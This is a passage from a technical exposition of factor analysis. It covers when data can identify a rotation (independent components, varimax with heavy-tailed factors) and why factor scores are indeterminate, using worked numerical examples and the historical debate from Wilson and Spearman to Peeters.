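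With two oblique factors, the analyst has two angles to choose, and one suitable zero loading on each factor fixes both. These two zeros are a convention that the data cannot contradict, because any two-factor solution can be rotated to satisfy them. In Example B, the theory that verbal tests do not depend on the spatial factor, and spatial tests do not depend on the verbal factor, implies six zeros. The four extra zeros are predictions that the data could contradict, and Example B fits them perfectly.

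But a perfect fit doesn't show that the axes chosen from theory are the right ones, because a second analyst could specify the pattern of the general-and-contrast solution and get an equally good fit. Confirmatory analysis removes the freedom to rotate because the analyst has assumed the number of factors and the pattern of loadings. A test of fit can reject a pattern, but it can't distinguish between patterns that imply the same correlations.

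Exact zeros are also a stronger assumption than simple structure is in practice. *Temporal Functional Factor Analysis of Brain Connectivity* (2025) distinguishes rotation, which yields many small loadings, from shrinkage, which sets small loadings to zero. Unlike rotation, shrinkage can change the fit. In the 45° solution of Example B, replacing the loadings of .21 with zeros would lower the model's correlation between a verbal and a spatial test from .33 to 0, unless the analyst also let the factors correlate.

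Researchers often revise a rejected model by freeing some loadings until it fits. Browne regards this as exploratory, even though it is called confirmatory, and prefers rotation towards a partly specified target. That method brings the chosen loadings only as close to zero as the data permit, so a loading wrongly guessed to be zero comes out large. Confirming the final pattern then requires new data.

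### When the scores contain more than the correlations

The rules so far use only the correlations and the analyst's preferences. If the factors are normally distributed, the data contain nothing else that helps choose a rotation. Suppose two factors are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. How common a pair of scores (f₁, f₂) is depends only on f₁² + f₂², its squared distance from the origin. A plot of many people's scores therefore looks the same from every angle, and the rotated factors are also independent and normal. If the unique parts are normal too, the means, variances and correlations completely describe the distribution of the test scores, and every rotation implies the same distribution.

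Now suppose that each factor equals +1 or −1 with equal probability, so people fall at the four corners of a square. After a 45° rotation, the new factors are still uncorrelated, but they are not independent, because anyone who scores 1.41 or −1.41 on one must score 0 on the other. An analyst who knows that the factors are independent can reject this rotation. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell in effect showed in 1860 that the joint distribution of independent variables looks the same after every rotation only if the variables are normally distributed.

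Olav Reiersøl applied this kind of reasoning in 1950 to a straight-line relation between two variables, both measured with normally distributed error. The data determine the slope exactly when the true values are not normal. In 1994 Pierre Comon gave a general account of independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals by looking for statistically independent components. If the observed signals are exact linear mixtures of independent sources, and at most one source is normal, they determine the sources up to order, sign and scale. Jennrich and Trendafilov's *Independent component analysis as a rotation method* (2005) applied the technique to factor analysis and offered it as a very different solution to Thurstone's box problem.

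Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, proved that varimax can do the same job for factors with heavy tails. They measure the tails by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution, and roughly speaking it is higher when extreme values are more common. A short calculation shows why it matters. Take two independent factors with variances of 1 and kurtoses of 3 + k₁ and 3 + k₂, and turn the axes by θ. The average fourth powers of the two new scores add up to

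6 + (k₁ + k₂)(1 − ½ sin² 2θ)

Applying Kaiser's formula to people's factor scores instead of to loadings amounts to maximising this sum. If k₁ + k₂ is positive, the sum is largest when θ is 0, at the true axes. (A turn of 90° gives the same value, but only swaps the factors and reverses a sign.) For normal factors, the sum is the same at every angle. If k₁ + k₂ is negative, as with the factors that equal +1 or −1, varimax gives axes 45° away from the true ones.

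The main conditions of Rohe and Zeng's theorem are that the people are independent draws from one population, each person's factor scores are independent of one another, and every factor has a kurtosis above 3. With noisy data, the proof also requires the numbers of people and measured variables to grow together, and it limits how extreme the values can be. Under these conditions, principal components followed by varimax converge on each person's true factor scores, apart from the order and signs of the factors. Their main illustration uses 300,000 newspaper articles in place of people and 102,660 words in place of tests. In a plot of two components, the articles form streaks radiating from the origin, and varimax lines the streaks up with the axes.

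### Whether ability factors qualify

Ability factors probably do not meet these conditions, starting with independence. Browne reanalysed 24 psychological tests and found correlations of .41 to .52 among their four oblique factors. Thurstone's primary abilities were also correlated. An analyst could instead assume a general factor and uncorrelated group factors, but would also need to assume that these factors are independent. That is a stronger requirement, because uncorrelated variables can still be dependent.

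The second difficulty is that ability scores tend to be nearly normal, because they usually add up many items and because publishers commonly scale intelligence tests to a normal distribution. A different scale would change the kurtosis, so the tails of the scores are partly a product of the scoring. Small departures from normality would also be hard to use. If two factors each had a kurtosis of 3.1, the sum above would be only .1 higher at the true axes than at 45°. By a rough calculation, it would take about 19,000 people for this difference to reach two standard errors, even if the analyst could observe the factor scores exactly. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) derives conditions under which varimax works or fails as the excess kurtosis approaches zero or the number of factors grows.

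The analyst also cannot observe the factor scores exactly. Independent component analysis usually assumes little or no noise, whereas the unique variances in Example A run from 36 to 84 per cent. Rohe and Zeng allow a lot of noise, but they rely on very many variables, and ability batteries rarely contain more than a few dozen tests.

Their theorem applies equally to people and tests, which gives psychologists another route. If the loadings behave like independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, varimax can recover them even when people's abilities are normally distributed. Rohe and Zeng connect this with simple structure by proving that any variable that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. Thurstone looked for the same kind of pattern by eye. He plotted the loadings on each pair of factors and trusted a solution when most of the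 tests lay near the origin or along two streaks. He did not trust axes drawn through an even scatter. In Rohe and Zeng's view, he was unknowingly checking whether the data could identify the rotation.

A battery of equal clusters, with each test loading on one factor, passes the five-sixths mark only if it has seven or more factors. Thurstone and Thurstone's 21-test battery would just pass if each test loaded on a single factor, but Example B, where at most half the loadings are zero, would not. Passing the mark is sufficient but not necessary. Psychologists also design and select tests rather than drawing them at random. Thurstone and Thurstone chose most of their 21 tests for high loadings on one factor, so the clear streaks in their plots partly reflect that choice.

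## Why test scores do not fix a person's score on a factor

Suppose an analyst has settled the rotation, or has only one factor and so nothing to rotate, and knows every loading exactly. The factor model still does not determine each person's score on the factor. Infinitely many sets of scores satisfy the model, and two of these sets can rank the same people differently. Psychometricians call this score indeterminacy.

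Factor indeterminacy is a separate problem from rotation, although, as Johnson notes, writers often confuse the two. Unlike rotated factors, the rival factors in indeterminacy are not mixtures of one another, and the model's loadings and correlations are the same whichever one is used. Indeterminacy can therefore arise even with a single factor, as in Example A.

### Wilson's objection to Spearman

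The Harvard mathematician Edwin B. Wilson raised the problem in 1928, in a review of Spearman's *The Abilities of Man*. His argument starts from a count. A person who takes p tests supplies p numbers. The model explains them by m common factors and p unique parts, so it has p + m unknowns for each person but only p equations. In Example A, there are four equations and five unknowns:

x₁ = .8f + e₁
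x₂ = .6f + e₂
x₃ = .5f + e₃
x₄ = .4f + e₄

Take someone who scores .9 on all four tests, meaning .9 standard deviations above the average. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.) We can choose any value of f we like, and the equations will supply unique parts to match:

| Factor score f | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .9 | .9 | .9 | .9 |
| 1 | .1 | .3 | .4 | .5 |
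| 2 | −.7 | −.3 | −.1 | .1 |

Each row reproduces the four test scores exactly. In the first row, the person has average general ability and does well on each test for a different reason. In the last row, the person has very high general ability and falls short of that level on three of the four tests.

The model also places conditions on the group as a whole, but too few to determine a single set of factor scores. The factor must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the unique parts must be uncorrelated with it and with one another. In Example A, these requirements amount to six conditions on f: its mean, its variance and its correlations with the four tests, which must equal the loadings. With 1,000 people, an analyst must choose 1,000 factor scores that satisfy only these six conditions. Testing more people adds unknowns without adding conditions.

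Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, credits Wilson's review with the first treatment of the problem. In the usual account, Wilson tried to explain it to Spearman at a Harvard dinner soon after the book came out, but neither Spearman nor the other guests could follow the argument. Wilson then pursued the problem by letter, and later in publications over more than a decade.

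Spearman replied in 1929 that the indeterminacy would disappear if the battery included one test that correlated perfectly with g. This is true, but a psychologist who had such a test could measure g with that test alone. The mathematician H. T. H. Piaggio gave a better defence in the 1930s by proving that the indeterminate part of g vanishes as the number of suitable tests grows without limit.

P. Lovie and A. D. Lovie revised the usual account in 1995, using unpublished letters as well as the published papers. In their account, Spearman and Wilson disagreed partly because they had different scientific aims, and not only because Spearman failed to grasp a mathematical correction. Spearman wanted a workable theory of ability, while Wilson wanted its mathematics to be sound.

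### Making a factor with a coin

Wilson's count shows that many solutions should exist. Piaggio showed how to construct them for one factor. Hyman Kestelman extended the method to several uncorrelated factors in 1952, and Louis Guttman extended it to correlated ones in 1955. The method takes the best estimate of the factor from the test scores and adds a component unrelated to them.

The best estimate is the weighted sum of test scores that comes closest to f, in the sense that the average squared error is as small as possible. To find such weights, a statistician would normally need a sample of people whose values of f were known. Here there is no such sample, but the weights depend only on the correlations among the tests and the correlations between the tests and f. The data supply the first, and with one factor the second are simply the loadings. The weight for test i is

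bᵢ = (λᵢ/ψᵢ)/(1 + S), where S = Σᵢ λᵢ²/ψᵢ

In Example A, S = .64/.36 + .36/.64 + .25/.75 + .16/.84 = 2.86, so the estimate is

f̂ = .58x₁ + .24x₂ + .17x₃ + .12x₄

A test's weight rises with its loading and falls with its unique variance. The first test therefore has more than four times the weight of the fourth, although its loading is only twice as large.

The error f − f̂ must be uncorrelated with every test, since otherwise the analyst could use that test to improve the estimate. The variance of f is then the variance of f̂ plus the variance of the error. The variance of f̂ is

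ρ² = S/(1 + S) = 2.86/3.86 = .74

The same number is the squared correlation between the factor and its best estimate, which psychometricians call the determinacy of the factor. The factor must have a variance of 1, so the estimate leaves .26 of that variance unexplained.

To fill the gap, take any variable s that is uncorrelated with every test and has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Multiply it by the square root of the missing variance, and add it to the estimate:

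f = f̂ + √(1 − ρ²) s

In Example A, √.26 is .51. The variable s need not have anything to do with ability. It could be the result of a coin toss for each person, with heads counting as +1 and tails as −1. The factor score is then the estimate plus .51 for people who get heads, and the estimate minus .51 for people who get tails. If we reverse the coin's meaning, we get another factor from the same tosses:

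| Person | Estimate | Coin | Factor score, heads = +1 | Factor score, heads = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | Heads | 1.51 | .49 |
| B | .50 | Tails | −.01 | 1.01 |
| C | −.30 | Tails | −.81 | .21 |
| D | −.80 | Heads | −.29 | −1.31 |

Person A is far ahead of person B on the first factor and well behind on the second. C and D also change places.

Both columns satisfy the model. Each has a variance of .74 + .26 = 1 and the right correlations with the tests. For the first test, the estimate contributes .575 + (.243 × .48) + (.173 × .40) + (.123 × .32) = .80, and the coin contributes nothing because it is uncorrelated with the tests. The same calculation gives .6, .5 and .4 for the other three tests.

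The unique parts are whatever remains, eᵢ = xᵢ − λᵢf, and they have all the properties that the model requires:

- The covariance of eᵢ with f is λᵢ − λᵢ = 0.
- The covariance of eᵢ with eⱼ is rᵢⱼ − λᵢλⱼ − λᵢλⱼ + λᵢλⱼ = rᵢⱼ − λᵢλⱼ, which is 0 because the loadings reproduce the correlations.
- The variance of eᵢ is 1 − 2λᵢ² + λᵢ² = 1 − λᵢ², as before.

(A covariance is the average product of two variables' deviations from their means. For standardised variables it equals the correlation.)

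So a variable determined partly by a coin toss explains the correlations among the tests, leaving no correlation among people with the same value of it. Guttman also proved the converse. If a variable f qualifies as the factor, then f − f̂ is uncorrelated with every test and has a variance of .26, so f is the sum of f̂ and an added part that meets the same conditions. The true cause of the scores, if there is one, is also one of these variables. Its added part is a real feature of the people tested, but the four tests provide no linear information about it.

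With several factors, the same steps give

f = ΦΛ′Σ⁻¹x + Qs

The first term contains the best estimates of the factors. In the second, s now contains one arbitrary variable for each factor, all uncorrelated with the tests and with one another. Q is any square matrix for which QQ′ = Φ − ΦΛ′Σ⁻¹ΛΦ, the variance and covariance that the estimates lack. Each factor has its own ρ².

Johnson compares two versions of the factor in Example A, one with a normally distributed added part and one with a strongly skewed one. The two versions have different implications about human ability, because only the skewed one implies a small group of people with exceptionally high ability and no matching group at the bottom. An analyst who has good reason to assume that the factor is normal can add that assumption to the model and reject both the skewed version and the coin.

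But infinitely many normal versions remain, since s can be any set of random draws from a normal distribution. Requiring f to be fully independent of the unique parts, not just uncorrelated with them, does not generally help either. If a person's test scores are compatible with a range of factor scores, we can draw a new factor score for that person at random from the range, using the probabilities the model assigns. If we do this for everyone, the new variable has exactly the same statistical relationship to the tests as the old one. Non-normal data can therefore identify the rotation, as the theorems on independent components show, without determining the scores.

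### Why the estimate cannot replace the factor

All versions of the factor contain the same estimate, f̂, and differ only in the arbitrary part. f̂ cannot itself be the factor, because without the arbitrary part it does not satisfy the model's requirements.

In Example A, the estimate f̂ has a variance of .74 instead of 1. If we keep the loadings and subtract .8f̂ from the first test, the remainder has a variance of .19 instead of .36, and it correlates .55 with the estimate when the correlation should be zero. The remainders of the first and second tests correlate −.38. Because the estimate is made from the test scores, it includes part of what is unique to each test.

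Rescaling the estimate to a variance of 1 does not fix this. Its correlation with the first test would be .93 instead of .8, and the remainders would still be correlated. Maurice Bartlett's alternative estimate has the opposite fault, a variance that is too large. With a single factor, it is f̂ divided by ρ², so its variance is 1.35. Johnson notes that in Example A the two estimates give identical scores once standardised. They therefore rank people identically, and both fail to equal the factor for the same reason.

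Johnson concludes that, in models where the tests are weighted sums of the factors, the analyst can have factors that account for all the correlations and are unrelated to the remainders, or factors that the test scores fully determine, but not both. In his view, this makes factor analysis a clear case of inference to the best explanation, because it gives up some accuracy in predicting the test scores to obtain a common cause.

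The estimate is still useful because it limits what a person's factor score is likely to be. Someone who scores .9 on all four tests has an estimate of 1.0. If the factor and the unique parts are normally distributed, the factor scores of people with this estimate are also normally distributed, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of .51. The middle 95 per cent of these scores lie between 1.0 − (1.96 × .51) and 1.0 + (1.96 × .51), or between about 0 and 2. This range extends from the average score to a score higher than that of about 98 per cent of people.

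The range is wider if we don't assume a normal distribution. Johnson suggests using Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance and guarantees that at least 95 per cent of values lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean. If the added part is independent of the tests, the range for the same person's factor score is then about −1.3 to 3.3. Few distributions come near this worst case. Neither range allows for sampling error, because the loadings in Example A are exact.

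### The cone of possible factors

The two factors made from the coin differ as much as any two versions of the factor in Example A can. We can see why by drawing each variable as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between the variables, so uncorrelated variables are at right angles and variables with a correlation of 1 point the same way.

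All weighted sums of the tests lie in a flat space, which we can picture as a tabletop. The factor is an arrow of length 1 that rises from the table at an angle. Its best estimate is the shadow it casts on the table under a light directly overhead. The shadow has length ρ, so the angle α between the factor and its shadow satisfies cos α = ρ. In Example A, ρ = √.74 = .86, so α is about 31°.

If variables are drawn as vectors, the space spanned by the tests can be shown as a plane. The tests fix the factor's projection onto this plane, and the model fixes the factor's length at 1, but neither fixes the direction in which the factor leaves the plane. In a three-dimensional picture, the factor can point above or below the plane. More dimensions allow more directions, because any variable uncorrelated with the tests provides one at right angles to the plane. All the vectors that qualify make the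 same angle α with the projection, so they form a cone around it. Peeters extends the picture to several factors, each with its own cone.

Two arrows on opposite sides of the cone are 2α apart, and no two arrows on it can be further apart than that. The lowest possible correlation between two versions of the factor is therefore

cos 2α = 2cos² α − 1 = 2ρ² − 1

For Example A, this is (2 × .74) − 1 = .48, the cosine of about 61°.

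Algebra gives the same result and also covers the cases in between. If two versions use the added variables s and s*, they share the estimate, so their correlation is

ρ² + (1 − ρ²) × (correlation of s with s*)

The two versions correlate least when s* is the reverse of s. The correlation between s and s* is then −1, and the correlation between the two versions is 2ρ² − 1. Guttman proposed this minimum as an index of how indeterminate a factor is. If s and s* come from separate coin tosses, they are uncorrelated, and the two versions correlate ρ², or .74.

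A minimum correlation of .48 means that one version of the factor explains only 23 per cent of the variance of its opposite, since .48² = .23. Yet the best estimate correlates .86 with both, which most psychologists would consider a strong correlation. No version is a compromise among the others, because each has an opposite with which it correlates only .48. The estimate, in the middle of the cone, is the only variable equally close to all the versions, but it isn't a factor.

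When ρ² = .5, the angle α is 45° and the two sides of the cone are at right angles, so the minimum correlation is zero. Two uncorrelated variables can then both qualify as the same factor, with the same loadings on every test. Each still correlates .71 with the estimate.

The minimum correlation can be close to zero even without extreme numbers. If we drop the first test from Example A, the other three tests give ρ² = .52 and a minimum correlation of .04. If ρ falls to .6, the minimum correlation is −.28, so people who score high on one version of the factor can tend to score low on another.

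### Confirmatory models and components

Confirmatory analysis can remove the freedom to rotate, but it does not remove score indeterminacy. Peeters lists the contrary belief as a common misunderstanding. The construction takes Λ, Φ and Ψ as given, so it applies however the analyst arrived at the loadings, even if some were fixed at zero.

Suppose theory has fixed the six zero loadings in the correlated solution of Example B. Each factor then has a ρ² of .85. An analyst can still construct two verbal factors that have identical loadings on all six tests but correlate only .71.

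Rotating the factors can move indeterminacy from one factor to another but can't remove it. In the general-and-contrast solution of Example B, ρ² is .89 for the general factor and .73 for the contrast. After a 45° rotation, ρ² is .81 for both factors, which leaves the total unchanged.

Factor scores are also indeterminate in structural equation models, which relate factors to one another and to outside variables, because these models contain the same common factors. Allowing the unique parts to correlate with one another doesn't remove the indeterminacy. Johnson points out that Guttman's theorem requires only that the unique parts are uncorrelated with the factors and that none of them is a weighted sum of the rest.

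Principal components avoid the problem because each component is a weighted sum of the test scores, so each person has exactly one score on it. The drawback, as Steiger notes, is that the parts of the tests that the components do not account for cannot be uncorrelated. In Example A, the parts of the first two tests that the first component does not account for have a covariance of .48 − (.81 × .74) = −.12.

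These leftover correlations may matter little to a researcher who wants a reproducible summary of four test scores, but they matter more to one who hopes to have found the scores' common cause.

### Tests with no unique variance

There is one kind of exception, which Spearman relied on in his reply to Wilson. It occurs when a test has a unique variance of zero. Psychometricians call this a Heywood case, after H. B. Heywood, who wrote about it in 1931. With one factor, such a test has a loading of 1 or −1 when standardised, so it is identical to the factor apart from its sign. The tests then account for all of the factor's variance, ρ² is 1, and the cone narrows to a single arrow.

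Guttman's original proof did not cover Heywood cases, but psychometricians have since extended it to them. Suppose a factor is determinate, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the tests. Any test with a nonzero weight adds its unique part to the sum. But the factor must be uncorrelated with all the unique parts, and these are uncorrelated with one another, so nothing in the sum can cancel them. A factor is therefore determinate exactly when it is a weighted sum of tests that have no unique part. If every unique variance is above zero, no such tests exist, and no finite set of tests determines the factor completely.

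With several factors, one Heywood case is usually not enough. Suppose that two factors are uncorrelated and that a test with no unique variance loads .8 on the first and .6 on the second. Then

x₁ = .8f₁ + .6f₂

for every person. This fixes one mixture of the two factors exactly, but not either factor by itself. A person with x₁ = 1 could have f₁ = 1.25 and f₂ = 0, or f₁ = .5 and f₂ = 1. Now add another test with no unique variance and loadings of .6 and .8. There are two equations for two unknowns, and f₁ = (.8x₁ − .6x₂)/.28. In general, the tests determine all m factors only if at least m tests have no unique variance and the loadings of m of them are not redundant, meaning that none of these tests is a weighted sum of the others.

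Heywood cases do turn up when analysts fit factor models, but they seldom bring the good news that this argument might suggest. Suppose that we use only the first three tests of Example A, and that the second and third correlate .192 instead of .30. The formula for the first loading then gives

λ₁² = (.48 × .40)/.192 = 1

and the first test appears to measure the factor perfectly. If the correlation were any lower, the squared loading would exceed 1 and the unique variance would be negative, which is impossible. A chance difference in a modest sample could produce either result.

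A real test also contains some random error, which counts as part of its unique variance. If two equivalent forms of a test correlate .90, about 10 per cent of each form's variance is error, so its true unique variance can't be less than about .10. When the estimated unique variance is zero, the cause is therefore more likely to be a small sample, too many factors or too few tests for each factor. The reported ρ² of 1 then results from the faulty estimate, and people's factor scores are as indeterminate as before.

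## How large the score indeterminacy is, and whether more tests remove it

Rival versions of the factor in Example A can correlate as little as .48, partly because the battery has only four tests. Adding tests narrows the cone of possible factors, as long as one factor still explains all the correlations. If every test has the same loading λ, the sum S in the formula for determinacy is pλ²/(1 − λ²), and the formula becomes

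ρ² = pλ²/(1 + (p − 1)λ²)

The table uses loadings of .6. If the factor and the unique parts are normally distributed, 95 per cent of people with the same test scores have factor scores that differ from their shared estimate by no more than the value in the last column.

| Tests | ρ² | Minimum correlation | 95% of factor scores lie within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | .69 | .38 | 1.09 |
| 10 | .85 | .70 | .76 |
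| 50 | .97 | .93 | .36 |
| 100 | .98 | .97 | .26 |

The first few tests help most. After that, it takes about four times as many tests to halve the distance in the last column.

High loadings can make up for a small battery. Beauducel and Hilger (2023), in *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?*, suggest that an estimate should share at least half its variance with the factor, and preferably 80 or 90 per cent. With loadings of .6, it takes 8 tests to reach 80 per cent and 16 to reach 90. With loadings of .4, it takes 21 and 48, and with loadings of .8 only 3 and 6. (They give .69 as the loading at which four tests reach 90 per cent, but this is the squared loading. The loading itself is .83.)

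Ward, in *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory*, points out that with equal loadings ρ² equals the reliability of the whole battery, as given by the Spearman–Brown formula. Psychologists use this formula to predict how reliable a test becomes when they lengthen it. A scale with a reliability of .80, which many researchers would accept, therefore has a minimum correlation of .60. With only two tests that correlate 1/3, the minimum correlation is zero. Ward recommends at least six to eight items per scale, and preferably more. But in Ward's illustration, where single items have a reliability of .25, six items give a minimum correlation of .33 and eight give .45.

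In *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy*, McDonald objected to the minimum correlation as a measure of indeterminacy and preferred the traditional indices. The minimum correlation can be calculated from ρ², so his objection is about what a factor is.

Ward also uses a 1971 result by Peter Schönemann. With p tests and m uncorrelated factors, the values of ρ² for all the common factors and unique parts add up to p. There are p + m of these values, so their shortfalls from 1 add up to m, however many tests there are. With one factor and four tests loading .6, the factor accounts for .31 of the shortfall and the four unique parts for .69. With 100 such tests, the factor accounts for only .02, and each unique part for about .01.

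### Determinacy in published studies

Peeters dates the revival of interest in factor indeterminacy to papers by Schönemann and Wang in the 1970s. Researchers still rarely report determinacy, but for a one-factor solution a reader can calculate it from the published loadings.

Spearman's 1904 table of school subjects is a favourable case. Loadings of .96, .88, .80, .75, .67 and .65 reproduce its correlations to within about .06 and give a ρ² of .95 and a minimum correlation of .90. More than half of S comes from Classics, whose unique variance of .08 is estimated from the scores of 22 boys. Without Classics, ρ² is .89 and the minimum correlation is .78.

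The second-order factor that Thurstone and Thurstone found in the Chicago children is much less determinate, because their 60 tests measure it only through six abilities. If we knew every child's exact scores on the six abilities, S would be 2.86, ρ² would be .74 and the minimum correlation would be .48. These happen to be the same values as in Example A. For the Chicago children they are upper limits, because the six abilities are also indeterminate.

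Peeters explains that higher-order factors are generally more indeterminate because each has only a few lower-order factors to represent it and inherits their indeterminacy. Adding tests of the same kinds reduces the indeterminacy only a little. In the hierarchical solution of Example B, the general factor has a ρ² of .60 and a minimum correlation of .20. An unlimited number of verbal and spatial tests would determine the verbal and spatial factors exactly, but the general factor would still have only these two indicators, which correlate .51. Its ρ² could rise no higher than .67, and its minimum correlation no higher than .35. Raising these limits would require new kinds of test. With ten kinds whose factors also correlate .51 with one another, the limits would be .91 and .82.

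Calculated values of ρ² also assume that the model is right and its loadings are accurate. Beauducel, Hilger and Weide (2023) note that simulations have found biased determinacy coefficients when the tests have only a few response categories, as questionnaire items usually do. Loadings can also differ from person to person, for example because some people use reasoning for a task that others do from memory. Beauducel, Hilger and Weide (2025) report that such differences can lower the true determinacy considerably and may not be detectable from the correlations.

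Separate norms for two groups can lower determinacy too. If the groups differ by the same amount on every test, a one-factor model cannot separate this difference from the factor, so removing it through separate norms also removes some of the variance the tests share. Beauducel and Hilger calculate that, with ten tests loading .6 within each group, removing a difference of half a standard deviation lowers ρ² from .88 to .85. With five tests and a difference of .81 standard deviations, ρ² falls from .83 to .74, and returning it to .83 would take four more tests.

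### Regression scores and Bartlett scores

The estimate f̂, called the regression score, is already the best weighted sum of the tests, so changing the estimate cannot raise ρ². Bartlett's score ranks people the same way as the regression score when there is one factor, but can rank them differently when there are several, because Bartlett chose his weights so that a person's score on one factor does not depend on their standing on the others.

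In the correlated solution of Example B, Bartlett's verbal score uses only the verbal tests. The regression score also gives some weight to the spatial tests, because verbal and spatial ability are correlated. The regression score shares 85.4 per cent of its variance with the verbal factor, and Bartlett's score 84.8 per cent. A researcher would choose the regression score to get the best guess about each person's verbal ability, or Bartlett's to keep spatial ability out of the verbal score. Beauducel and colleagues add that Bartlett's score loses more determinacy when loadings differ between people.

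Many researchers add up the test scores. When there is one factor and the loadings are equal, the sum ranks people in the same order as the regression score. In Example A, where the loadings are unequal, the sum shares 67 per cent of its variance with the factor, compared with 74 per cent for the regression score.

### Correlations with variables outside the battery

Psychologists often want to know how a factor relates to a variable outside the test battery, such as job performance. *The Relationship between External Variables and Common Factors* (Steiger, 1979) proves the range of possible correlations between a factor and such a variable.

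The range comes from the arbitrary part of the factor, √(1 − ρ²) s. The covariance of f̂ with the outside variable is fixed by the data; call it c. The tests also predict some share R² of the outside variable's variance. Since s is unrelated to the tests, it can correlate only with the part they do not predict, and its correlation with the outside variable can be anything from −√(1 − R²) to √(1 − R²). The factor's correlation with the outside variable therefore lies between

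c − √((1 − ρ²)(1 − R²)) and c + √((1 − ρ²)(1 − R²))

Suppose that a rating of job performance correlates .40, .30, .25 and .20 with the four tests of Example A. Then c is .37 and R² is .19, so the limits are .37 ± .46. One version of the factor correlates −.09 with job performance and another correlates .83, although both have the same loadings on all four tests. Even a variable uncorrelated with every test can correlate as much as .51 with some version of the factor, as the coin does.

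A structural equation model would usually give a single value of .50 here, because it assumes that job performance is uncorrelated with the unique parts of the tests. Each test's correlation with performance is then its loading times the factor's correlation with performance. The data fit this assumption but don't establish it. The ratios .40/.8, .30/.6, .25/.5 and .20/.4 all equal .50, but they would also equal each other if the covariances between performance and the unique parts were proportional to the loadings, as they must be for every other value in the range. For the factor to correlate .83 with performance, for example, the unique part of the first test would have to correlate −.44 with it. A psychologist may have good reason to think this unlikely, but the reason has to come from knowledge of the tests and the job.

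Waller's *faBounds*, a function for the statistical program R, computes both limits and the correlations with the unique parts that each limit would require. More tests narrow the range. With 100 tests that each load .6 on the factor and correlate .30 with job performance, the limits on the factor's correlation with job performance are .38 and .61.

### Two ways to extend the same battery

As p grows, ρ² in the equal-loadings formula approaches 1 for any nonzero loading. This is Piaggio's limit, and defenders of the factor model have often relied on it. They regard the tests in use as a sample from an infinite domain of tests of the same factor, and argue that the whole domain would determine each person's score.

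Mulaik and McDonald (1978), in *The Effect of Additional Variables on Factor Indeterminacy*, showed that adding infinitely many tests does not single out one factor for the original tests. An infinite series of added tests determines one factor, but another series that fits the original tests equally well can determine a different one.

For example, one psychologist could add tests that each load .6 on f, and another could add tests that each load .6 on f*, where f and f* are the two factors made from the coin in Example A. If the new tests have unrelated unique parts, a new test in either series correlates .48, .36, .30 and .24 with the original four, and .36 with the other new tests in its series. One factor fits either extended battery perfectly. With enough tests, the first psychologist can recover everyone's score on f and the second everyone's score on f*. Both can say that they have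 found the factor behind the original four tests, even though their two sets of scores correlate only .48.

The two psychologists could discover the disagreement by giving both series to the same people. A test from one series would correlate only .17 with a test from the other, instead of .36, so a single factor would no longer fit. But they could not tell from the combined data which series had extended the original battery correctly.

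Steiger objects that writers who appeal to an infinite domain never explain how to define it without circularity. If the domain consists of all tests that measure the same factor as the current ones, a psychologist can't decide which tests belong without already knowing what that factor is. In 1990 Mulaik proposed that researchers add new tests in a sequence of studies and check whether the earlier factors still hold up. Steiger replies that even if every check succeeds, the scores are only as determinate as the largest battery makes them. If a check fails, the researcher can blame the choice of tests, the people tested or chance, and most of these excuses lead to no testable hypothesis.

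Adding tests is a more serious check on the one-factor model than Steiger allows, though he is right that a limit doesn't describe the scores from the battery in hand. With four tests, the data could violate only two independent conditions. With ten tests there are 35, and with 100 there are 4,850. A psychologist who finds that one factor explains the correlations among 100 varied tests has learned a good deal about those tests, and at loadings of .6 has also raised the minimum correlation to .97. The psychologist still has to choose the new tests by some standard other than their fit to the model, such as a prior account of what counts as a reasoning problem, because the remaining tests can be expected to fit if misfitting ones are thrown out.

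### When an infinite battery is enough

Even an infinite battery of tests that fits the model perfectly may leave a factor indeterminate. In *The Determinacy of Common Factors in Large Item Domains*, Rozeboom (1982) derived bounds on how well tests can predict their factors. These bounds show when an infinite battery determines some of its factors.

Adding tests may not remove the indeterminacy if the new tests are weaker and weaker. Suppose the first test loads .6 on a single factor, the second .3, the third .2, and the kth .6/k. Then S never exceeds .81, so ρ² stays below .45 and the minimum correlation stays negative.

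Peeters's theorem, published in June 2026, covers any number of factors, correlated or not, and gives conditions under which the indeterminacy disappears. It concerns the table

(Φ⁻¹ + Λ′Ψ⁻¹Λ)⁻¹

which contains the variances and covariances of the factors that their best estimates leave unexplained. With one factor, this is simply 1/(1 + S), or 1 − ρ². Peeters proves that every entry goes to zero as the number of tests grows without limit, and that no finite number of tests is enough. All versions of each factor then converge on its estimate, and the estimates take on the distribution of the factors, whether or not that distribution is normal. The main conditions are:

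- The number of factors is finite and fixed, and the same model holds for every size of battery.
- Each factor influences a fixed share of the tests, so its tests multiply along with the battery.
- The nonzero loadings, measured relative to the unique parts, never fall below some positive minimum.
- No factor's column of loadings is a weighted sum of the other columns.

The third condition excludes the series of progressively weaker tests. The fourth excludes the hierarchical solution of Example B, where each test's general loading is the sum of its verbal and spatial loadings and ρ² for the general factor levels off at .67.

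As stated, the conditions still allow an exception. Suppose there are two uncorrelated factors. Three tests load .6 on the first alone, three load .6 on the second alone, and every later test loads .5 on both. The later tests determine the sum of the two factors ever more closely but provide no information about their difference. The ρ² of each factor levels off at .81, and its minimum correlation at .63. The added tests must therefore also keep distinguishing the factors. Peeters seems to intend this, since he describes the theorem as applying when the signal from all the factors grows with the battery.

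The first condition is the hardest for psychologists to meet. However many tests are added, each must depend only on the factors already in the model and a unique part of its own. Ability batteries have tended to gain factors as they grow. Thurstone and Thurstone had seven factors with 21 tests and ten with 60. If every six new tests brought a new uncorrelated factor, and each test loaded .6 on its own factor, ρ² would stay at .77 and the minimum correlation at .54 in a battery of any size. Peeters has hundreds or thousands of variables in mind, and concludes that the factor model may not suit the traditional behavioural survey.

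## The dispute over what score indeterminacy means

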